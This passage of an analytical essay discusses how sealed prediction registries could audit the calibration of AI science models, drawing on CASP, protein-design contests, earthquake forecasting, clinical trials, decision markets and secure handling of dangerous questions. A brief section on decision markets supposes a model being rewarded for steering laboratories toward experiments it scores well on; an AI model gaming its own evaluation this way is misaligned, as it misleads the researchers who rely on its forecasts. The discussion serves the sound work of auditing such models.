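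A registry could be added to a contest like this without changing the rules. Before the laboratory starts work, the custodian of a gated model would seal the model's estimate of the chance that each entrant's design will bind. The custodian would see the designs only after the contest closed, so it could not have run the experiments first, and it would not have chosen the questions. Anthropic's funding would make this contest a poor place to audit Anthropic's own models.

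The 5,000 designs would be worth much less than 5,000 independent predictions, though. Suppose each of the five challenges has a single target and 1,000 designs. If outcomes within a challenge have a correlation of 0.1 after allowing for the model's probabilities, the contest is worth about 50 independent predictions. If the correlation is 0.01, it is worth about 450. Nobody can know the correlation beforehand, so an auditor would do better with 50 targets and 100 designs for each, which would be worth about 460 independent predictions even if the correlation were 0.1.

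Robots produce the same imbalance on a larger scale. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, announced in February that they had cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by 40%. Zhang reports in *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计，原定“人机大战”临时改赛制* that the robots had carried out about 30,000 experiments. Michael Jewett's group at Stanford had set the previous standard, and his students had done 1,231 experiments by hand. Jewett asked who would find the better recipes if both sides had robots, and Ginkgo organised a contest to find out.

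The contest was to run from mid-October to the end of the year. OpenAI's agents and teams of scientists would submit recipes for three proteins without knowing which ingredients the other side had chosen, and robots would carry out the instructions. The goal of the first round was to make the most green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost, which is easy to measure. Later rounds would also judge whether the protein had folded correctly. Three rounds in about eleven weeks is fast enough for any audit, but three proteins are very few, however many recipes the robots try. Ginkgo is also OpenAI's partner, so an audit of an OpenAI model would need a different laboratory.

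OpenAI already tests its model on questions of this sort. The biological tests in the addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 include predicting the function of SHP2, a signalling protein, and the packaging of AAV capsids, the virus shells that carry many gene therapies. A registry could collect probabilities for variants that no laboratory has measured yet.

### CASP and the shapes of proteins

Determining a protein's structure by experiment can take months or years, much longer than measuring binding. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has nevertheless tested structure predictions every two years since 1994. Teams receive a protein's amino acid sequence and predict the three-dimensional shape into which it folds. CASP avoids most of the wait by looking for laboratories that have nearly finished determining a structure.

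When a laboratory expects to publish a structure soon, it gives CASP the sequence and keeps the rest confidential. CASP asks the laboratory not to release papers, preprints, database entries or conference material about the structure until modelling is over. Laboratories that have already deposited a structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, can keep the entry on hold and mark it as a CASP target. In return, CASP invites the laboratories to co-author papers in a special issue of a journal. CASP has collected 1,300 targets in sixteen rounds this way.

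Some of these tests are retrospective, since the laboratory may know the structure before the predictions arrive. CASP then depends on the laboratory to keep the result secret, as OpenAI's test with Dyno did. But CASP's targets come from many laboratories, so a leak at one would spoil only that laboratory's targets.

CASP (2026) scheduled the first targets of its seventeenth round for the week of 27 April and the last for 31 July. Automatic servers usually had 72 hours to respond and human teams two weeks, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. CASP released each protein complex twice, first without the number of copies of each chain and then with it. The second release let a team that had got the number wrong show whether it could fit the right parts together. Modelling was due to close on 31 August, and the laboratories had until 1 September to hand over their data. Assessors worked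 through the autumn, before a conference in Rome that was due to start on 30 November.

A CASP round takes about 31 weeks from first target to published results. If the first GPT-Rosalind had entered, OpenAI would have replaced it before CASP released the last target, and GPT-Rosalind-6 would have appeared before anyone saw a score. However, much of the delay comes from the assessors' work and the conference date. A program could score most targets as soon as the experimental data arrived.

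A project called CAMEO already tests predictions faster than CASP does. Each weekend the Protein Data Bank publishes the sequences of structures that it will release the following Wednesday, and CAMEO sends some of these sequences to prediction servers before the release. Many of the structures resemble known ones, so they are easier to predict than CASP's, but an auditor could have new outcomes every week.

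Partway through the season, CASP (2026) had received 25,945 submissions from 186 groups. They covered 31 protein targets, 35 RNA targets and 5 that combined the two or included DNA, so an audit of a single model would have only 71 targets in two years. Each target contains many smaller predictions, because entrants have to estimate how accurately they have placed every amino acid. If a typical target had 300 such estimates, and the errors within a target had a correlation of 0.1, the round would be equivalent to about 690 independent predictions.

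These estimates make CASP unusually relevant to an audit of probabilities. CASP considers a structural model to be of very limited value without a reliable estimate of its accuracy. For proteins, it has found the model builders' own estimates consistently reliable. This year it extended self-assessment to RNA and DNA structures, and to proteins with drug-like molecules attached. Other groups also have two days to estimate the accuracy of models they did not build.

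General-purpose AI agents seem to be much worse than specialised structure programs at judging their own predictions. Zheng (2026) tested leading coding agents in *Dream-Folding-Bench*. The agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but they were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. GPT-Rosalind is a language model that uses tools, so the good record of specialised structure programs is no reason to trust its confidence.

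CASP has rules against some common ways of making a record look better than it is. A team may submit five models per target, but CASP separately counts the one designated number 1, so a lucky fifth attempt need not decide the ranking. Assessors may not compete in the part they assess, and entrants may not contact them directly. CASP publishes every prediction. It is less strict about measures. Assessors may add new ones, though they also apply the old ones where possible.

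The choice of targets is a bigger problem for calibration. CASP's organisers look for structures on which current methods fail, and their rule of thumb is that a protein AlphaFold 3 models well is probably too easy. Like SciPredict's selection of hard questions, this can make a calibrated predictor look overconfident. The organisers also say that good targets have become harder to find. As models improve, fewer questions can distinguish between them.

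The first reports of this year's results come from the winners. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, cite the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which entered jointly with a team from Nankai University. The center says the joint team came first in several categories, including single proteins, immune complexes and the estimation of model accuracy. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among the structures they produce, so its success depends partly on identifying the good ones.

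Even a contest this well established can run out of money. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024) records an award of $638,990 for that year, under a grant that ended on 31 May 2025. At that rate, two years of CASP cost about $1.3 million, or $18,000 for each of the 71 targets, not counting the experiments, which the laboratories pay for. Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold programs had won in 2018 and 2020, filled the funding gap, so a leading maker of structure predictors is now paying for the test of them. One of its scientists, John Jumper, also sits on CASP's advisory board. Outside assessors and unpublished structures limit what a sponsor could do with that position, but a new registry should arrange several years' funding before it starts.

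### Epidemics and earthquakes

Epidemic forecasts settle within weeks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a flu forecasting challenge since 2013, and in recent seasons teams have predicted hospital admissions in each state up to a few weeks ahead. Fifty states and a season of 30 weeks give 1,500 outcomes for each forecasting distance. These outcomes are not independent, because usually a single wave of flu crosses the whole country each year. A model that is wrong about this winter's strain will be wrong nearly everywhere. Hospitals also correct their counts later, so the registry has to specify in advance which day's figures it will use.

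Earthquake predictions settle even faster, since a forecast for tomorrow can be checked the day after, and seismometer records leave little doubt about what happened. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) tested such forecasts in California between August 2007 and August 2018, running 27 forecasting models automatically and storing over 50,000 next-day forecasts. *Potency-weighted scoring metrics for assessing CSEP Forecasts* describes each forecast as a grid of squares a tenth of a degree on each side, with an expected number of earthquakes in every square for each of 100 magnitude ranges.

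CSEP ran the earthquake models itself, so their builders could not skip a difficult day or adjust a forecast after a tremor. The custodian of a gated model would be unlikely to hand over its weights, but it could provide the same safeguard by letting an auditor run a fixed version on a schedule on the custodian's own computers.

In those eleven years California and its surroundings had 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or above. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* found that about a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two thirds with their locations and 95% with their magnitudes. A test of locations alone would have missed that most models were poorly calibrated on the number of earthquakes. Newer models and models fitted to smaller earthquakes did best.

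The information in this test comes mainly from the 597 earthquakes, about 54 a year, rather than from the 50,000 forecasts. On most days nearly every square had no earthquake, so a model that always forecast zero would have had an excellent Brier score. If the earthquakes were independent, chance would move the total by up to 8% in either direction 95% of the time, so the test could detect a model whose forecasts were off by clearly more than that. In 14 weeks California would have about 15 such earthquakes, and chance could then move the total by up to half. Aftershocks come in clusters, so the true margins are wider than both figures.

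Rankings from a single year are of little use either. *Potency-weighted scoring metrics for assessing CSEP Forecasts* (2025) gives more weight to large earthquakes, because predicting those matters most. California had 44 qualifying earthquakes in 2014, three of them in the largest 5%, and only 18 in 2017. One model, STEP, came first in 2012, second in 2014 and last in 2017. The paper's summary gives STEP a slight advantage in one passage and its main rival, ETAS, better typical results in another. It also describes the models as too similar, which would make it harder for any test to separate them.

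CSEP needed eleven years of unchanged models to get its answer. No AI company would keep a commercial model unchanged for that long.

### Replications, clinical trials and large physics experiments

Replication studies, in which a new team repeats published work, take months to years, and people have to agree beforehand on a rule for what counts as a successful replication.

Clinical trials are slower, and they are what drug companies most want to predict. A phase II trial, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, often takes two or three years, and the results are often reported late. It can also be unclear whether a trial succeeded. If "success" means that the drug goes on to phase III, a trial of an effective drug may count as a failure because the company abandoned the drug when a competitor got there first. If it means a significant result on the main outcome,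 scoring the prediction fairly depends on the sponsor not changing that outcome.

Insilico Medicine, a drug-discovery company, is unusual in having published dated forecasts of clinical trials from its own model. Its inClinico system estimates whether a drug will pass from phase II to phase III. The company posted its first predictions on a public preprint server in 2016. In 2023 it reported that 79% of the published forecasts whose trials had produced results by then were right.

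Publishing the forecasts committed the company to them, because anyone could check them later. But the 79% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because roughly 70% of drugs in phase II go no further, and someone who predicted failure every time would be right about 70% of the time. With 20 finished trials, the standard error would be 9 percentage points, so the lead over that simple rule could easily be luck. The company also scored the forecasts itself, and the share of correct predictions doesn't measure calibration.

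The other difficulty is that seven years passed between the first forecasts and the 2023 report, and AI systems changed greatly in that time. A good score for the 2016 forecasts would be very weak evidence of how well a model on sale in 2023 could predict.

Large physics experiments produce some of the clearest measurements in science, but settling a prediction can take decades. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists at CERN announced its discovery in 2012. An auditor could expect only a handful of comparable results in a year.

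The following table compares the fields. "Estimate" marks rows that give only an order of magnitude, based on ordinary practice.

| Field | Wait for an outcome | Outcomes per year | Who measures | How clear | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | A day | 36,500 from 100 stations, worth about 1,200 independent ones | Weather services | Very | Estimate |
| World events | Days to months | About 900 in FutureEval | Contest staff, from public reports | Fairly; 9% annulled | Metaculus |
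| Machine-learning experiments | Hours to days | As many as the computing budget allows | A program | Very | Estimate |
| Protein binding | A few weeks | Over 5,000 in one contest, on few targets | An automated laboratory | Very, except near the threshold | Adaptyv; wait is an estimate |
| Making proteins outside cells | About four weeks per contest round | About 30,000 in one project | Robots | Very for quantity, less for folding | Zhang |
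| Protein and RNA structures | Up to seven months | About 35, averaged over two years | Structural biologists | Very | CASP |
| Epidemics | Weeks | 1,500 per forecasting distance, from one wave | Hospitals and health agencies | Fairly; counts change later | Estimate |
| Earthquakes in California | A day | About 54 earthquakes | Seismometer networks | Very | *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* |
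| Replication studies | Months to years | Dozens | Independent teams | Depends on the rule | Estimate |
| Phase II trials | Two to three years, plus reporting | Several hundred | Drug companies | Fairly | Estimate |
| Large physics experiments | Years to decades | A handful | Large collaborations | Very | Estimate |

For a restricted biology model, protein assays are the obvious place to start. They can be finished before the model version is replaced, independent laboratories can run them cheaply, and they cover the work customers use the model for. The auditor's main task is to find enough different targets.

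### Joining slow experiments late

A registry can cover slow sciences by collecting predictions near the end of an experiment, as CASP does. A trial may have treated its last patient while the list showing who got the drug and who got the placebo is still locked. Nobody knows the result yet, but it may be only weeks away. Physicists often create such a moment on purpose. In the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, two people outside the collaboration kept secret a clock setting that the physicists needed to calculate their result. A prediction sealed just before the physicists received the setting would have been fully prospective and settled almost at once.

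A registry can also reuse its open questions when the model changes. If it adds ten trials a week and each takes 100 weeks to finish, then after two years 1,000 trials are under way and ten finish every week. If a new version's predictions for all 1,000 are sealed on its release day, 140 of them settle in the first 14 weeks. From then on, the number of outcomes per version depends on how many questions settle each week, not on how long each one takes. If 500 phase II trials a year reported results, a version that lasted 14 weeks would have about 135 outcomes, enough to expose gross overconfidence if the trials are reasonably independent.

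The registry would need to build up the stock for two years before it could work at full capacity. It should count only trials whose planned end fell within the 14 weeks, since trials that stop early tend to be failures. If one of these trials is due to end later than planned, the registry should keep its prediction open and report the number of such delays, because they may not be random either.

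Predicting a trial's result in its final weeks is also easier in some ways, because researchers may have published earlier results for the same drug and the company's behaviour may contain hints. The score then measures forecasts made weeks ahead, but a company deciding whether to start a trial needs one made years ahead. The registry can keep the predictions of retired versions and score them when the trials end. Those scores would come too late to help anyone decide whether to use those versions, but they would gradually show how much accuracy the models lose the further ahead they predict.

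Near the end of an experiment, more people also have access to information that could reveal the result. OpenAI announced in June that Novo Nordisk uses GPT-Rosalind to analyse complex datasets and test hypotheses. Amgen and Moderna are customers too. Employees of these companies could give the model data from their own trials during ordinary work. An auditor of GPT-Rosalind should therefore prefer trials run by organisations that do not use it, and should have the custodian produce the answers with a fresh copy of the model that has no access to customers' files.

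## Whether quick questions tell us about slow or dangerous ones

A registry for a gated biology model would probably begin with protein assays, because their results arrive within weeks. But a drug company may care more about a trial that ends in 2030, and a government may care most about questions that nobody should discuss in public. To rely on the registry, both would have to assume that a model with a good record on assays is reliable elsewhere too, and the evidence so far gives them little reason to assume that.

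### Three fields of biology

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, present EDB-Bio, a retrospective test from the company Edison Scientific. It contains 96,000 hypotheses from three fields:

- whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells;
- whether a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow;
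- whether a genetic variant influences a human trait.

The model receives the results of up to 16 other experiments, some closely related to the hypothesis and some irrelevant, and outputs the probability that the hypothesis is true. A published measurement that the model has not been shown establishes whether the hypothesis is true. Half of the hypotheses in each field are true.

In July the team tested GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, which had Brier scores of 0.288 and 0.277, both worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But given one true and one false hypothesis from the same field, Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6-sol about 74%. The models' main fault was poor calibration, with most of their probabilities too low.

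The 50:50 balance may explain part of this. In the source data, only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and the cells need the gene in about 10% of the gene and cell line pairs. Suppose a model is calibrated on hypotheses of which 10% are true. Discarding eight of every nine false ones balances the set but raises the odds of each remaining hypothesis ninefold, so the model's 30% predictions come true 79% of the time. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little and made their ranking worse, so the balance is probably not the whole explanation.

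Opus 5's calibration also varied greatly between fields. On genetic variants, its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 8 percentage points on average, and its Brier score of 0.20 beat the base rate. On drug effects, the average gap was 33 points and the Brier score was 0.34. An auditor who tested Opus 5 only on genetic variants would have approved a model that was badly miscalibrated about drugs.

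Igoe and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3, to give better probabilities. To see whether the improvement carried over to a new field, they trained three versions on two fields each and tested each version on the field left out of its training. The table gives calibration error (lower is better) and discrimination (higher is better).

| Field left out | Measure | Before training | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
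|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | Calibration error | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| Drug effects | Discrimination | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| Genes that cells need | Calibration error | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.008 |
| Genes that cells need | Discrimination | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.086 |
| Genetic variants | Calibration error | 0.116 | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Genetic variants | Discrimination | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.105 |

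Training on only the other two fields gave 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration that came from training on all three, but almost none of the improvement in discrimination. The model learned roughly how high its probabilities should be, but not which hypotheses in the new field were likely.

Even the calibration was not good. The remaining error was about five times that of the model trained on all three fields, which corresponds to a typical gap of 15 to 23 percentage points between stated probability and observed frequency. The model beat a constant prediction of 50% only on the genes that cells need, where its Brier score was 0.234.

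This result is only suggestive for an audit. All three fields had the same 50:50 balance, so a model that had learned from two of them to answer about 50% on average would also have the right average in the third. Igoe and colleagues accept that this may explain the transfer. In a laboratory, hypotheses would come true at their natural rate, and the trained model would probably be far too confident. By the same arithmetic as before, its 50% predictions would come true about 10% of the time. The test was also retrospective and used public data, some of which the models may have seen in training. It measured whether the benefits of training carry over, but an auditor wants to know whether a good score carries over.

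### When the claims come from somewhere new

The base rate did change in the replication challenge that the Center for Open Science ran in 2025 and 2026. Teams built automated systems to predict whether published research claims would hold up when somebody repeated the study with new data. The claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, a US defence research programme on the social and behavioural sciences, and those in the third from a separate project on health behaviour.

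| Round | Claims scored | Claims that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

Before the second round, the organisers gave the teams the first round's outcomes to train on. Seven of the 15 teams were new, so better entrants may explain part of the improvement, but training on the outcomes probably helped a great deal. Someone predicting ten-year trials has few recent outcomes like these to learn from.

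In the third round the systems still separated the stronger claims from the weaker ones fairly well, but their calibration was worse. Among the claims they rated very likely to replicate, far fewer did than predicted. The center suggests that the teams had got used to the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds. That can be only part of the reason, since raising all of a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities by 10 percentage points adds just 0.01 to its Brier score. A team that would otherwise have scored 0.20 would have scored 0.21, still comfortably better than 0.25.

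The fall in the replication rate from 55% to 46% could also be due to chance, because with 41 claims the rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The published comparisons also use each team's best-scoring model, which makes the results of every round look better. In its account of the second round, the Center for Open Science wrote that models would have to score consistently below 0.20 before automated prediction could be a practical way of assessing research.

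In EDB-Bio, where the base rate stayed fixed, much of the calibration carried over but the discrimination did not. In the replication challenge, where the base rate fell, calibration worsened more. Both results fit the idea that a model's calibration in a new field depends heavily on having the right base rate for that field.

An auditor can partly check this without waiting for outcomes. Roughly 30% of drugs in phase II advance further, so a model that gives 1,000 current phase II trials an average 55% chance of success is probably much too optimistic, unless drug development has suddenly improved. Passing this check would not show that the model can tell good drugs from bad ones, or that its 90% predictions are reliable.

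### Longer waits

The Forecasting Research Institute has used simulated worlds to test how well AI systems predict different distances into the future. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 language models written reports on cities in Micropolis (the open-source version of *SimCity*), games of Freeciv and epidemics in a disease model. They then replayed each world from the same saved point, usually 1,000 times, to estimate the true probabilities.

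Models that predicted well in one simulated world did not necessarily do so in another. On questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate in the city simulator, but none did in Freeciv.

Forecasts of quantities also got worse further into the future. In the city simulator, the average error beyond what chance made unavoidable was almost 80% higher for forecasts ten game years ahead than for forecasts three years ahead. In Freeciv, Lee and colleagues asked the models for a level that the outcome had a 75% chance of staying below. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded that level 56% of the time instead of 25%. The same fault appeared when the models forecast historical measles cases in the United States, so it is not limited to games. Lee and colleagues ran the models at the lowest available reasoning settings, and longer reasoning might have improved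 the forecasts.

Researchers who ask long-term questions get few answers, even after years of waiting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including experts and superforecasters, for predictions on 172 questions about risks to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the predictions on the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. One aim was to find out whether people who did well on these questions held different views about the long-term risks. Even if they did, nobody can yet say whose long-term views are right.

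### Experiments that nobody runs

If a laboratory uses a model to choose its experiments, the model's advice determines which of its predictions anyone can score. Suppose a model gives 100 protein designs a 70% chance of binding and another 900 designs a 5% chance. The laboratory makes only the first 100, and 70 of them bind, so the scored predictions are perfectly calibrated. But if 15% of the other 900 would also have bound, the laboratory has missed 135 working proteins by following the model's advice, and the record doesn't show the model's error because nobody tested those designs.

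Drawing audit questions at random from the experiments that laboratories plan to run does not fully solve this problem, because a laboratory that plans with the model's help will already have dropped the experiments the model advised against.

The same gap in the record can give forecasters a reason to lie. Economists and computer scientists have studied this in decision markets, where experts predict the results of several possible actions and a decision maker then picks one. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire one of two software developers. Current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. One expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%.

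The expert earns a reward for improving a forecast only if the manager hires the developer it concerns. If the expert makes an honest correction, B still looks better, so the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. The expert does better by claiming that B is hopeless, because the manager then hires A and rewards the correction. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that ordinary proper scoring rules also fail with a single expert, which is closer to the case of one AI model. A model has no use for money, but a developer who trained it on its own scored record could reward it for steering laboratories towards experiments on which it scores well.

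Chen and colleagues prove that honesty can be strictly the best policy only if every possible action has some chance of being the one taken. Their remedy is to choose partly at random and divide each score by the chance of the action that was chosen. Let *d* be the known chance that the laboratory runs an experiment, and let *s* be the expected score of the model's prediction about it. Summed over all the possible experiments, the expected total is

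$$\sum d \times \frac{s}{d} = \sum s$$

Weighting each experiment's score by the inverse of its chance of being run cancels that chance out of the expected score, so the forecaster can't gain by influencing which experiments take place. The same weighting corrects for the experiments nobody ran, because an experiment with a one-in-ten chance of being run counts ten times, standing in for nine similar ones that weren't.

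In the protein example, the laboratory could give each of the 900 rejected designs a one-in-ten chance of being made. It would make about 90 of them, and 13 or 14 would bind, instead of the four or five that the model predicted. Testing about 53 designs would give an 80% chance of detecting this error, so 90 is enough. At around $200 per design, the extra 90 would cost about $18,000.

This method makes the overall score less precise, because a few results carry most of the weight. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of equally weighted experiments is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the laboratory's 190 experiments are equivalent to about 110. If it made only one in a hundred of the rejected designs, it would run nine extra experiments, each counted a hundred times, and all 109 experiments would be equivalent to only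 about 11.

In a decision market, the operator's largest possible loss grows without limit as the chance of taking the least likely action approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that the decision maker must sometimes take an action that the forecasts rate as worse, so a laboratory would sometimes have to spend money on experiments that will probably fail.

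Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried the remedy on real research. They had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published online experiments would replicate. The team then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest market prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. They scaled up the traders' payoffs for the random pair to offset those experiments' small chance of being selected.

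The market's predictions were close at the extremes. It predicted that 87% of the top group would replicate, and 83% did. For the bottom group, it predicted 30%, and 33% did. But experiments with predictions closest to 50% were unlikely to be selected, so the results barely test the market's accuracy in the middle range.

The random pair also shows how much a few heavily weighted results can change an estimate. Of the 14 experiments that replicated, ten were in the top 12 and four were in the bottom 12, so neither of the random two replicated. Each of those two stands for 8.5 experiments, which puts the estimated replication rate for all 41 at 34%. If both had replicated, it would have been 76%.

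Some experiments must never be selected. If a model predicts that a drug will damage patients' livers, nobody may give them the drug even one time in ten to test the prediction. This method therefore can't check such warnings, which may be among the model's most valuable predictions.

### Conditional forecasts

A model that advises a laboratory mostly makes conditional forecasts, and companies already sell them. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* offers to forecast the outcome with the condition and without it at the same time, so that the two forecasts stay consistent.

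A year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did poorly on conditional questions. Experts there have since told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement and that AI systems probably still trail the best human forecasters on such questions.

Alexander also distinguishes conditional from causal forecasts. A drug that enters a phase III trial is more likely to work than one that does not, because companies take only promising drugs that far. That makes "if this drug enters phase III, it will probably work" a good conditional forecast. But entering the trial doesn't make the drug work, so the forecast is not a reason for a company to start a trial.

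Lee and colleagues tested both types. In Freeciv, models first forecast an event, then learned one true fact about what happened later in the game and forecast the event again. In the 185 cases in which the fact should have moved the probability by more than five points, each model moved its forecast in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the models misjudged the size of the change so badly that on average their second forecasts were no better than their first. No model beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used the event's frequency in other games.

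Igoe and colleagues found a related fault in models' predictions about biology. As EDB-Bio revealed experimental results one at a time, every model changed its probabilities by more than the results justified. Even the trained version with the best Brier score changed its probabilities by more than twice as much as it should have. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a model will respond sensibly to a new result.

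The models did better on interventions. In the disease simulator, Lee and colleagues told them that a quarter, half or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine, and asked how many people would then become infected. All 23 models in the comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. However, the researchers also told the models that the vaccine cut the risk of infection per exposure by 95%. A laboratory usually asks a biology model about an intervention because nobody knows how strong the effect will be.

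A registry can test causal forecasts directly if the experiment is randomised. The custodian would seal one probability that tumours shrink in treated mice and another that they shrink in untreated mice. The laboratory would then choose at random which mice to treat, so both predictions could be checked and the difference between the two groups would be the effect of the treatment.

### Predictions that change what happens

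A sealed prediction can't influence its own outcome, but a customer who reads a prediction often acts on it. Suppose each attempt at an experiment has a 15% chance of success, and the laboratory makes three attempts if the forecast chance of at least one success is 20% or higher, but only one attempt if it is lower. A forecast of 39% leads to three attempts, which together have a 39% chance of at least one success. A forecast of 15% leads to one attempt, which has a 15% chance. Either forecast is correct once the laboratory has read it, so no calibration test could show which was better, though the first makes success more than twice as likely.

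Other predictions become wrong because they are published. Suppose the chance that flu will overwhelm a city's hospitals is 70% if the city does nothing and 20% if it runs a vaccination campaign, and the city runs the campaign whenever the published forecast is 50% or more. Publishing a forecast that high lowers the risk to 20%, and publishing a lower one leaves it at 70%, so no published forecast can be correct. If the forecast is sealed and the city does nothing, 70% is correct. If the same forecast were published, it would be scored as badly overconfident, even though it led the city to reduce the risk.

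A sealed audit therefore measures how well a model predicts what happens when its answer is kept secret. This is the right test of the model's knowledge, but customers read its answers and can act on them. Bengio and colleagues expect an honest predictor to forecast "the downstream effects of its own deployed outputs". Such a predictor could honestly give one probability for a sealed entry and another for an answer it predicted the city would read. The model should therefore be told, for each entry, who will see its answer and when.

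An auditor can measure the effect of disclosure by having the custodian seal predictions for a set of experiments, then showing a random half of them to the laboratories. In the example above, suppose laboratories that saw no forecast made three attempts, and those that saw a forecast of 15% made one. About 54 experiments in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in success rates. But such a study requires letting some laboratories give up too early, and the laboratories would have to agree to this beforehand.

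### Questions too dangerous to publish

Some predictions should stay secret even after their outcomes are known. A question about whether a particular mutation helps a virus escape a vaccine could give a malicious reader an idea, whatever the answer. Public tests avoid such questions, and EDB-Bio contains no clearly harmful hypotheses. So public tests are least likely to cover the knowledge that leads a custodian to restrict a model.

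Some of these questions get answered anyway, because secure laboratories study dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and treatments. The custodian could publish only a hash of the batch and the number of predictions in it. A third party with the necessary security clearance could then open the predictions, check them against the laboratory's results and publish the overall scores.

Even a score can reveal a secret if it covers too few questions. A Brier score of 0.0049 for a single question means the model gave it either 7% or 93%, and anyone who knew the outcome would know which. The third party should therefore publish rounded scores for groups of perhaps 50 or more questions. It should also give the base rate and the number of void questions, unless these would reveal too much.

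The public can't recompute these scores, but a second cleared team could repeat the scoring. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that the arithmetic was right without revealing the entries, but it would not show that the questions were representative or that the laboratory's results were true.

If a system withholds dangerous answers, as LawZero proposes, the third party might have nothing to score on the riskiest questions. But in LawZero's design, the predictor is separate from the software that decides whether to release its answers, so a cleared examiner could record the predictor's probabilities before that software blocks them. The examiner should also score the system with the block in place, because customers use that version.

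The other approach is to ask harmless questions that call for similar knowledge. An auditor could ask how mutations affect the AAV shells used in gene therapy instead of how they affect a dangerous virus. AAV is not known to cause disease, so anyone could check the questions, the answers and the score.

Simulations can supply harmless questions about rare disasters too. In the city simulator, Lee and colleagues asked about 940 events with true probabilities of 5% or less, averaging 1.5%. Each model's average forecast was between 5% and 30%. Because they had picked events with low true probabilities, even a calibrated forecaster with imperfect information would have seemed to overestimate them. Still, a model that overestimates small risks tenfold could lead a laboratory to abandon a lot of safe work.

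Testing the model on harmless questions doesn't show whether the result carries over to dangerous ones, and EDB-Bio gives reason to doubt that it would. The custodian may also have made the model behave differently on dangerous subjects, by removing material from its training data or training it to refuse. Its probabilities on those subjects could be much worse than on harmless questions that look similar to a biologist.

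A cleared examiner could test whether the model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones by scoring it on real dangerous questions and matched harmless ones, then publishing only the comparison. A small sample would reveal only a large difference. Suppose the model makes predictions on 50 questions of each type, giving each prediction a 90% probability, and 90% of the harmless predictions come true. The examiner would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true rate for the dangerous predictions was about 67% or lower.

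When an experiment is too dangerous for anyone to run, even a cleared examiner can only check the model's predictions for consistency and compare them with specialists' opinions. The specialists may be wrong for the same reasons as the model, since neither has had results from the experiment to learn from.
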